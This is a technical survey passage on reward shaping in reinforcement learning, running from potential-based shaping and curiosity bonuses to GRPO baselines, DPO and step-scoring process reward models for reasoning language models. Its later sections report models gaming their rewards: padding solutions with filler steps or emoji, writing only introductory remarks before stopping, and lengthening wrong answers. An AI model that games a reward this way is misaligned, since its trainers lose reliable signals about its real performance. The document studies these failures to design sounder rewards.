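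Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, took the second route. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, compared pairs of camera images of a simulated robot arm and labelled which was closer to the goal. The researchers trained a network on these labels, used its output as the potential, set the potential to 0 in terminal states, and recomputed the stored rewards whenever the network changed. To test the effect of errors, they replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. Even when every label was wrong, agents eventually learned to open a door, though they started more slowly than agents without shaping. When the researchers instead added a learned score of this kind directly to the reward, the errors interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks.

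### Turning advice into a potential

People often give advice about actions, such as "go right or down", rather than states. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning any such advice into a potential that changes over time. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the method's guarantee to leave optimal policies unchanged is wrong.

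Let e(s,a) be the adviser's reward for action a in state s, for example 1 for moving right or down and 0 otherwise. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second table of action values, Φ(s,a), for a reward of −e(s,a). Once this table has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s,a) = −e(s,a) + γΦ(s',a'),

where a' is the next action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = e(s,a). The added reward has the form of a potential difference, yet it equals the advice itself. An agent that receives it is in the same position as one that receives the adviser's reward directly, and bad advice can mislead both.

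Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that the method was safe because the sum telescopes to −Φ₀, and they set the initial table Φ₀ to zero. Behboudian and colleagues found that this holds only for the first action the agent ever takes. For an action at a later time t, the sum starts from the table in force at that time, so

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ_t(s,a).

Unlike an ordinary potential, Φ_t depends on the action, so it can change which action has the highest value.

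The test used a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ at 0.3 and an adviser who gave 1 for each move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1. If the agent receives the advice as reward, stepping away and coming back forever is worth 1 + 0.09 + 0.09² + …, or about 1.10. Agents trained with the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with extra exploration.

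Adding Φ_t(s,a) back whenever the agent compares actions corrects the flaw directly. With this change, agents found the goal despite the bad advice. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. The table starts at zero and becomes more negative for recommended actions during training. The correction uses the latest, most negative entries, while the agent's value estimates still reflect earlier ones, so for a time the correction discourages the actions the adviser recommends.

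Behboudian and colleagues therefore took the advice out of the reward. In their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the original reward alone and picks the action with the highest value of Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the advice has no influence, so the agent can settle on the same policy as one that never received advice. With PIES, the agent recovered from the bad advice on the small grid, and good advice sped up learning on a 20-by-20 grid and on the pole-balancing task.

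The fading schedule matters, though. On the small grid, the researchers tried several schedules for each adviser and kept the best, which lasted 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tell in advance which schedule to use.

### A bonus the agent pays back

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (PBIM), from 2024, gives the agent its curiosity bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, which deducts them all. Each deduction must be larger than the original bonus to make up for discounting. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.9 and the bonuses on the first two steps are 1 and 0.5. The last step deducts 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9, or about 1.79. Discounted by two steps, that is 1.45, which equals the value of the two bonuses at the start (1 + 0.45).

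Every complete episode therefore has a total bonus of zero. In the middle of an episode, future bonuses will cancel, leaving only the deduction for bonuses already received, which the current action can't change. The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on actions taken after it. Bonuses based on visit counts or prediction errors satisfy this assumption, but empowerment, a bonus for states from which the agent's actions have a large influence on the future, generally does not.

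A bonus that sums to zero over an episode can still guide learning because the deduction comes only at the end. The agent quickly learns which actions earn the bonus, and only much later learns that it is deducted. This delay can also mislead the agent. Curiosity bonuses are nearly always positive, so every episode ends with a large penalty, and the agent may at first learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. One variant, tested to prevent this, subtracts the average bonus from each step before the last.

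They generalized the method by subtracting each bonus after a chosen delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. The subtraction can also be spread over several steps, as long as each bonus is deducted exactly once in total, adjusted for discounting, and never before the agent receives it. They proved that this family, generalized reward matching (GRM), contains every potential-based addition that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies.

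The main test was DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. The bonus for the nth visit to a square in one episode was α/n. In the setting with the strongest distraction, α was 0.025 and γ was 0.995. Reaching the goal one step later reduces the goal's discounted reward by at most 0.005, while a fourth visit to the same square gives a bonus of about 0.006, so the agent can gain by turning left and right on the spot before moving on.

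| Bonus in DoorKey (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995) | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Paid back at the end | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Paid back at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Paid back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Paid back after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

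Agents with the plain bonus learned to reach the goal but took unnecessary steps on the way. Subtracting the bonus at the end made them faster, but they still took about 13 more steps than agents whose bonus was subtracted after a shorter delay. The optimal policy was the same in all these cases, so the extra steps came from incomplete learning. In the mildest setting (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99), the plain bonus did little harm. Agents with it converged sooner than those whose bonus was subtracted at the end, after 1.46 million steps rather than 1.67 million, and took only about one more step per episode.

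A second test used a task that needs no curiosity, walking along a cliff edge to a goal. The bonus came from random network distillation (RND), in which one neural network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar states. In the first version of the work, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that agents with the plain bonus never reached the goal, while agents whose bonus was later cancelled, with the average subtracted, did as well as agents without a bonus. In the later experiments, agents with the plain bonus did reach the goal, but they needed about 4,000 episodes to match the others, while agents without a bonus found the best route in about 500.

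### Correcting only the harmful part

Cancelling exploration bonuses with a deduction at the end of the episode fails when episodes are long. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a curiosity bonus to score at all. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, so with γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a deduction on the order of 10¹⁹ at the last. The researchers observed deductions this large during training, and the agents almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored. In DoorKey, with at most 640 steps and γ at 0.995, the same calculation gives about 25.

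Other methods also did worse than the plain RND bonus. The best delay tested was one step, which keeps the deductions small, but agents trained with it still scored significantly lower. An adapted version of PIES faded out the curiosity bonus over the first half of training. Its agents did well early on, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

Forbes and colleagues argued that requiring a potential is stricter than necessary, because it is enough that the best actions stay tied for best and every other action stays below them. For example, adding a second copy of the task reward doesn't change which actions are best, but no potential can produce that copy, because the copy's total depends on what the agent does. The repayment method would cancel the copy, along with the useful information it contains.

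An alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change the agent's preference. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward (V_E and Q_E) and future bonus (V_I). With a bonus F, an action that leads to s' has a combined value of Q_E + F + γV_I(s'), which ADOPS compares with the current policy's combined value, V_E + V_I. If the action is worse than the policy on the task alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action's combined value below the policy's. If the action is at least as good on the task, ADOPS raises the bonus if necessary to make the action's combined value at least as high as the policy's.

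In the parcel robot's hallway, walking is worth 9 and waiting one step first is worth 8.1. Suppose the robot's current policy is to walk, with an expected future bonus of 1, and waiting earns a novelty bonus of 3 now and 0.5 later. Waiting is then worth 8.1 + 3 + 0.5 = 11.6 in total, compared with 9 + 1 = 10 for walking. ADOPS cuts the bonus for waiting by slightly more than 1.6, which brings its total just below 10. If the immediate bonus were only 1, waiting would total 9.6 and ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged. The robot would still collect more bonus by waiting than by walking (1.5 compared with 1), which could not happen if the bonus came from a potential.

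The ideal form of the method compares each action with the optimal policy, whose values the agent does not know during training. The practical form uses estimates for the current policy instead, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the robot always uses the front desk, which is worth 6. Walking is better on the task, so ADOPS ensures that walking's combined value is at least equal to the desk's. The two may tie, in which case a learning algorithm could stay with the desk. Once the robot walks, the desk's combined value is strictly lower than walking's. The proof therefore assumes that training never ends at a policy like always using the desk, where changing one action looks no worse under the current policy and is strictly better once the agent adopts the change. It also assumes accurate value estimates, which agents do not have early in training.

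The researchers therefore tested a variant that leaves the bonus uncorrected at first and phases the correction in. They ran each version of ADOPS 20 times on Montezuma's Revenge. All three versions scored higher than PIES, with p-values below 0.0001, and also beat the repayment methods. The evidence that ADOPS improves on the plain RND bonus is weaker. The phased-in variant had the highest final scores and beat the plain bonus with a p-value of 0.038, but this was one of several comparisons on a single game. A version with half the bonus learned faster than the others, which suggests that the usual RND bonus is too large for this game. That would also explain why PIES did well while its bonus was shrinking.

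## Subtracting an average score when training language models

Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually subtract an average score as the baseline. The model receives a prompt x, such as a maths problem, and writes an answer y. A checking program or another model then gives the answer a reward R. The language model is the policy, because it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities.

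### Why a baseline drops out

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Williams published in 1992, samples an answer, multiplies its reward R by ∇log π(y|x), and changes the parameters by a small multiple of the result. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases the log-probability of the sampled answer fastest, so a higher reward means a bigger step toward making that answer more likely. Averaged over the answers the model might give, R∇log π(y|x) is the gradient of the expected reward.

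With a baseline b, the algorithm multiplies by R − b instead of R. This changes the average by −b times the average of ∇log π(y|x). Since ∇log π equals ∇π/π, that average is

Σ π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the answers always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The proof requires the baseline b to be the same for every answer to a given prompt, but b can differ between prompts. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the same argument to each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. In that version, the baseline may depend on the text so far but not on the next token.

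Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 9, and the model gives each a probability of one half. A single parameter controls the choice, and raising it changes log π at a rate of +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Baseline | Estimate if the model samples A | Estimate if it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
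| 9.5 (the mean) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 after A, 9 after B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the algorithm makes whichever answer it samples much more likely, and A's slight advantage shows up only after many samples. With the mean as the baseline, every sample gives the correct gradient. The noise vanishes only because the two answers are equally likely. If A had a probability of 0.9, the estimates would be 1 and −8.1 without a baseline, and 0.01 and 0.81 with the mean. In the last row, b depends on the answer, which the rule forbids, and the algorithm learns nothing.

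### An offset in the estimate and an offset in the reward

A baseline is a state-dependent offset in the gradient estimate. A designer could also add such an offset to the reward itself, for example by giving 5 extra points for any answer to a difficult prompt. If the episode ends after one answer, this also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the model doesn't choose its prompts and every answer to a given prompt gains the same 5 points. The offset is a case of potential-based shaping, with a potential of −5 at the prompt and 0 at the end, which gives a shaping reward of 0 − (−5) = 5.

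In a task with several steps, the agent's earlier actions determine which states it reaches, so it can choose actions that lead to states with a high offset. Suppose a coding assistant first decides whether to edit an existing program or start from a blank file, and then writes the code. Passing the tests gives a reward of 1, and γ is 1. The assistant passes 80 per cent of the time after deciding to edit and 60 per cent after starting from a blank file, so it should edit.

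| Change | Expected return for editing | Expected return for starting again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reward of 0.5 added when working from a blank file | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Each state's average subtracted from the second reward | 0 | 0 |
| Each state's average used as a baseline | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The extra 0.5 doesn't affect how the assistant writes code once it has a blank file, because any code earns the 0.5. But it makes starting again a better first move than editing. Subtracting each state's average success rate from the reward makes the two moves equally good, which removes the reason to edit.

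The same averages are harmless as baselines because each one affects only the credit for the action taken in that state. When the assistant writes code in the existing program, the algorithm credits that step with the reward minus 0.8. For the earlier decision to edit, it instead subtracts the first state's baseline from the reward. If that baseline is 0.7, editing gets an average credit of 0.1 and starting again gets −0.1.

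The designer could make the bonus for a blank file safe by deducting 0.5 when the assistant opens the file, which makes the bonus a potential-based term. Rewards for intermediate reasoning steps and offsets inside safety penalties also need this kind of check.

### How GRPO sets its baseline

A good baseline is close to the average reward for the prompt. Earlier methods often trained a second network to predict it, which is expensive when the model is large. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates it from a group of G answers that the model writes to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. It uses this number as the advantage of every token in the answer. (The full method also limits the size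 of each update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point.)

If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of about −0.58.

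The group mean seems to break the rule for baselines, because it includes the reward of the answer it is subtracted from. A leave-one-out baseline avoids this by averaging only the other answers. But the two differ only by a constant factor, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show in two lines. If the other answers have a mean reward of m, the mean of the whole group is (R + (G − 1)m)/G, and so

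R − group mean = (1 − 1/G)(R − m).

For a right answer in the example, the other seven have a mean of 1/7, so R − m is 0.857, and 7/8 of that is 0.75. Before the division by the standard deviation, including an answer in its own mean multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, which shrinks it without changing its direction. This factor is 1/2 for groups of two and 7/8 for groups of eight. Engineers can compensate with a higher learning rate if all groups are the same size.

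### When an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group

The leave-one-out baseline is unbiased because the other answers' rewards don't depend on the answer in question. That condition fails when the designer rewards variety. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that compare each answer with the others in its group. Some developers use these rewards to stop models from giving the same answer every time.

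Suppose two answers each receive a bonus of 1 if they differ. Both receive it or neither does, so subtracting the mean always removes it and the bonus has no effect on training. Gao and colleagues prove that a bonus based on comparing pairs keeps a third of its proper weight in groups of four, three sevenths in groups of eight, and less than half in groups of any size. For a simple bonus of this kind, the designer can compensate by tripling it in groups of four, but no multiple helps in groups of two.

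Losing part of the reward this way can defeat the purpose of training. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer yes to a survey question and 40 per cent answer no, and a designer wants the model to answer in the same proportions. If GRPO samples answers in groups of two, one suitable reward is twice the share of people who gave the answer, minus 1 if the other answer in the group is the same. Both answers get the same penalty for matching, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The remaining reward is 1.2 for yes and 0.8 for no, so GRPO trains the model to say yes every time.

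Gao and colleagues observed this with a 9-billion-parameter model on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion surveys. The squared error between the model's answers and the human ones was 0.20 before training and 0.49 after training with groups of two. Their corrected method, which credits each answer with the change it causes in the group's mean reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

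### Dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting the mean doesn't change the training objective, at least for ordinary rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation does. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1 − p)). This is smallest for prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so dividing by it gives those prompts extra weight. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

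In very large groups, the average update for a prompt is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over the prompts, while REINFORCE maximizes the average of p. Another common method, which trains the model only on its correct answers, comes close to maximizing the average of log p.

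The derivative is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt the model solves 99 per cent or 1 per cent of the time as on one it solves half the time.

Groups are much smaller in practice, which weakens the effect. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick derived an exact formula for the average update at any group size. It gives the following weights, relative to a prompt with a 50 per cent success rate.

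| Success rate | Relative weight, very large groups | Relative weight, groups of 8 | Groups of 8 with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 90% or 10% | 1.7 | 1.25 | 43% |
| 99% or 1% | 5.0 | 1.4 | 92% |

The fivefold weight falls to 1.4 because a group of eight can't represent a success rate of 1 per cent. If the mean and standard deviation were exact, a right answer to such a prompt would have an advantage of about 9.9, but a single right answer in a group of eight has an advantage of only √7, or about 2.6. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, in general, among groups with mixed results, right answers have too low an advantage on very hard prompts and too high an advantage on very easy ones.

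Groups with mostly right or mostly wrong answers move the model less than evenly split ones, even with the extra weight they get from dividing by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that the update with this division is the difference between the average direction for right answers and the average direction for wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. A group of eight with one right answer has 66 per cent of the multiplier of an evenly split group with the division, and 44 per cent without it.

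In a calculation for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, very easy and very hard problems contribute 13.9 per cent of the gradient in the large-group limit. Dividing by the standard deviation raises their share to 24.7 per cent. At a group size of eight, 44 per cent of groups have identical rewards and contribute nothing to the gradient.

### What the division does to the optimum

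The division never makes a wrong answer better than a right one, because 2·arcsin(√p) increases with p. If the model can answer every prompt correctly, the optimum is the same with or without the division. Davis and Recht therefore see no reason in principle to prefer one increasing function of p to another, although the choice may affect how training proceeds.

The optimum can change when the model can't do well on every prompt at once. Suppose only two results are possible on a pair of prompts. The first has success rates of 90 and 70 per cent, and the second has 100 and 50 per cent. The first has the higher average, 80 per cent against 75. But the sum of 2·arcsin(√p) is 4.48 for the first and 4.71 for the second, so GRPO with large groups favours the second. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant could not have this effect. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies each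 prompt's reward by a different number, which can change the optimum because the same parameters produce the answers to all the prompts.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether dropping the division helps. Liu and colleagues proposed dropping it, along with a second division discussed below, in a method they called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared Dr. GRPO with standard GRPO on school maths problems, using a model of about a billion parameters. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO scored 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs, and standard GRPO scored 52.6 per cent. The average gap between the methods was smaller than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs. Bay and Yearick found that the division helped in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, where GRPO improved the success rate on the hardest prompts and Dr. GRPO made little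 progress on them.

Dropping the division can also cause training to fail when a task has several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) reports a test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Average accuracy was 30.2 per cent with standard GRPO and 29.3 per cent without the division. But the share of correctly formatted outputs, which was 4.7 per cent before training, rose to 76.3 per cent with the division and fell to 0 without it. Normalizing the two rewards separately gave the best results on both measures.

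### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes wrong answers longer. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, the penalty per token is a tenth as large for a 1,000-token answer as for a 100-token one. If two right answers have the same positive advantage, the shorter one gets more encouragement per token.

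This division removes the guarantee for baselines. The algorithm now averages (R − b)∇log π(y|x)/L, where L is the length of the answer. For a fixed b, this is exactly the gradient of the expected value of (R − b)/L, so the baseline is now part of the objective. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, b is 0.5, so a wrong answer scores −0.005 if it has 100 tokens and −0.0005 if it has 1,000. The model can therefore improve the score of a wrong answer by making it longer.

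Liu and colleagues measured the length of answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning and became known for its increasingly long answers. On a set of maths problems, its right answers averaged 4,965 characters and its wrong ones 8,206. These figures are weak evidence of the bias, because the model it was trained from averaged 621 and 1,039, so wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones both before and after training. The researchers suggest this is because hard problems need longer answers and are also easier to get wrong.

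Liu and colleagues' direct comparison is more convincing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which divides by the length of each answer, and with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on five maths benchmarks were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published formula does not include it.

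Later papers disagree about the size of the effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is minor in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance at each step, and more serious in GSPO, a variant that limits updates one whole answer at a time. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's averaging wrote much longer answers when wrong than when right.

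Another widely used method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object that the balance between right and wrong answers then depends on their lengths. If wrong answers are twice as long on average, they have twice the influence. Their alternative averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers of each kind. They compared the three rules on two models and two sets of maths problems, training for 500 steps with groups of 16 answers.

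| Final accuracy, average of six benchmarks | Per answer (GRPO) | Per token (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k problems | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k problems | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris problems | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris problems | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced rule came first in three of the four cases, but it led by more than 0.3 percentage points in only one. DAPO's rule was meant to improve on GRPO's but did worse than GRPO's in three cases.

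The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms to the gradient. In Dr. GRPO, the greater influence of long answers is therefore part of the correct gradient, because dividing by a constant only rescales the sum. Huang and colleagues describe this influence as a bias and group Dr. GRPO with DAPO. However, DAPO and the balanced rule both divide by lengths that vary with the sampled answers, so the case for the balanced rule rests on its results in training.

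### Rewards learned from comparisons

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, no program can check the answer. Developers instead ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The usual model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r and that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

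The probability that people choose one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. They choose the first answer 88 per cent of the time whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. Adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of comparison data can reveal that function.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses this fact to train a language model on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. It starts from a standard objective: maximize the expected reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The best policy for this objective is

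π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) is not feasible because it requires summing a term for every possible answer. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the formula for r goes into the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers y₁ then depends only on how much more likely the trained model makes each answer than the reference model does. DPO adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that Z(x) also cancels when people rank more than two answers.

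DPO therefore treats two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as the same reward. This is harmless because both rewards have the same best policy. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator for every answer and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

Multiplying the reward by 3, by contrast, changes both the preferences and the policy. In the example, the probability of choosing the first answer rises from 88 to 99.8 per cent. The policy changes because the penalty for leaving the reference model makes the best policy spread its probability over several answers according to the size of their rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for an agent that takes many steps and earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, only potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states preserve the policy, as is the case for the Boltzmann-rational agent. When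 the agent takes a single step, the only shaping left is an offset for each prompt.

A reward model trained on comparisons between replies to the same prompt also has an arbitrary offset for each prompt. It might score a mediocre poem at 7 and an excellent proof at 4 without contradicting any of its data. This does no harm if the language model only answers the prompts it receives. But if the language model collects a score for each reply and can influence the next prompt, for example by steering the conversation towards poetry, it can raise its total without writing better replies.

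## Step-by-step rewards for reasoning models

A language model may write dozens of steps before it answers a maths problem. If the only reward is for the final answer, training penalises every step of a failed solution equally, including the good ones. A process reward model, a second network that scores the solution after each step, gives the training algorithm more detailed feedback.

Some developers train the step-scoring network on human judgements of whether each step is correct. Others have a program complete the partial solution several times, and train the network on how often it reaches the right answer. This second kind of score estimates the chance of final success, so it is a value V(s), where the state s is the problem plus everything written so far. Both kinds of score help in picking the best of several finished solutions. When designers use the scores to train the reasoning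 model, the effect depends on whether they reward the score itself or its change from one step to the next.

### Paying for the score or for its change

Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps, and γ is 1. The process reward model gives a score of 0.3 before the model has written anything, 0.5 after the first step and 0.9 after the second. The third step states the answer, and a checking program gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

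If the designer adds the scores after the first two steps to the reward, the model receives 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 in addition to the mark for its answer. It can then insert a filler step that restates the second step, which leaves the score at 0.9 and adds another 0.9 to the reward. With two filler steps, a wrong answer has a return of 3.2, while a right answer without filler has a return of 2.4.

If the designer instead adds the change in the score to the reward, the first step earns 0.2, the second earns 0.4 and a filler step earns nothing. The finished solution has a potential of 0, so the last step loses 0.9 and the total is −0.3. By the shaping theorem, this total is the same whatever the model writes. The last step's full reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one, which is the result minus the forecast. As with any potential, the forecasts don't have to be accurate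 to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

The final deduction is easy to leave out because it looks like a penalty for finishing. Without it, the total is the last score minus 0.3, so the model can raise the total by ending on text that scores well. As in the example of the two exits, the model may then earn more reward from a less reliable approach that ends on a higher score.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses potential differences of this kind, where the potential is a learned bonus for good reasoning. It sets the bonus to zero for the question alone, so the differences add up to the bonus for the finished response. The paper states a theorem that the optimal policy stays the same, but the potential form can't establish this because the total depends on what the model writes.

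### Filler steps and attempts to stop them

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on maths questions, giving it 5 for a right answer plus the sum of its step scores. The model learned to exploit the sum by writing many short steps, and eventually steps that contained only a word or an emoji. One solution had a return of 146.42. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 24.9 per cent before training and 30.6 per cent after training with the right-answer reward alone. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training questions, and it later fell further.

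Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step or dividing the scores by the number of steps did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers padded correct solutions with repeated or meaningless steps, some padded versions still earned a higher return than the originals under these rules. The researchers proposed two other remedies, Clip and Delta.

Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so steps that score above the threshold get zero and steps below it get a negative reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last step gets only the reward for the answer. In the three-step example, Delta gives the first two steps −0.4 and 0.9, which add up to the first step's score of 0.5.

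Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. In potential-based shaping, the added rewards from any step onwards sum to minus the score before that step, which the step can't change. Delta's rewards sum to the score after the step, so training still favours steps that score well, although the model gains nothing by writing more of them. This incentive is limited because a score adds at most 1 to a step's credit, while a right answer adds 5. A better score can therefore outweigh a drop of at most 20 percentage points in the chance of success.

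The remedies prevented the collapse, and with both of them the model's accuracy on MATH was 31.4 per cent. But the step scores added little. Across six models, training with the step scores and both remedies changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points, compared with the right-answer reward alone, when the models always chose the most probable next token. The gains were somewhat larger when the models sampled their answers at random.

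Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the problem comes from summing the step scores. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of human judgements of reasoning steps, and used it to train three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When they summed the scores, training collapsed almost immediately. The process reward model gave high scores to introductory remarks about how to approach a problem, so the models learned to write those remarks and stop before solving anything.

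Their alternative makes the return equal to the lowest score in the solution. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one is credited with that score, and later steps get no credit. To implement this, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights in a solution summing to 1. As T approaches 0, all the weight moves to the lowest score.

Models trained this way on step scores alone did about as well as models trained on checked answers, with 30 per cent as many training steps. The best model, which also received 10 per cent of its rewards from an answer checker, averaged 53.3 per cent on five maths benchmarks. But training sometimes collapsed within five updates after the checker marked long, highly repetitive answers as correct.

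The lowest score is not a potential difference either. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, which gives the model a reason to write fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues found models that wrote solutions with one step or none, and they chose their baseline partly to prevent the one-step solutions.

The table compares the rules on the three-step example, with any filler steps placed after the second step.

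| Added reward | Total | Total with ten filler steps | How the model can raise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each score | 1.4 | 10.4 | Write more steps |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Avoid steps that score below 0.7 |
| Delta | 0.5 | 0.5 | Begin with a high-scoring step |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.5 | Avoid low-scoring steps |
| Change in score, no final deduction | 0.6 | 0.6 | End on a high-scoring step |
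| Change in score, with final deduction | −0.3 | −0.3 | It can't |

### Measuring progress with a helper model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed paying each step for the progress it makes, as measured by a second language model. This helper, which they call a prover, tries to complete the solution from before the step and from after it. The step's reward is the change in the helper's success rate. In other words, it is the step's advantage under the helper's policy μ,

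A^μ(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s).

Writing a step always leads to the same next state s', which is the old text plus the new step, so Q^μ(s,a) equals V^μ(s'). Each reward is then a difference between successive values, and over a solution with N steps the rewards telescope to

V^μ(s_N) − V^μ(s₀).

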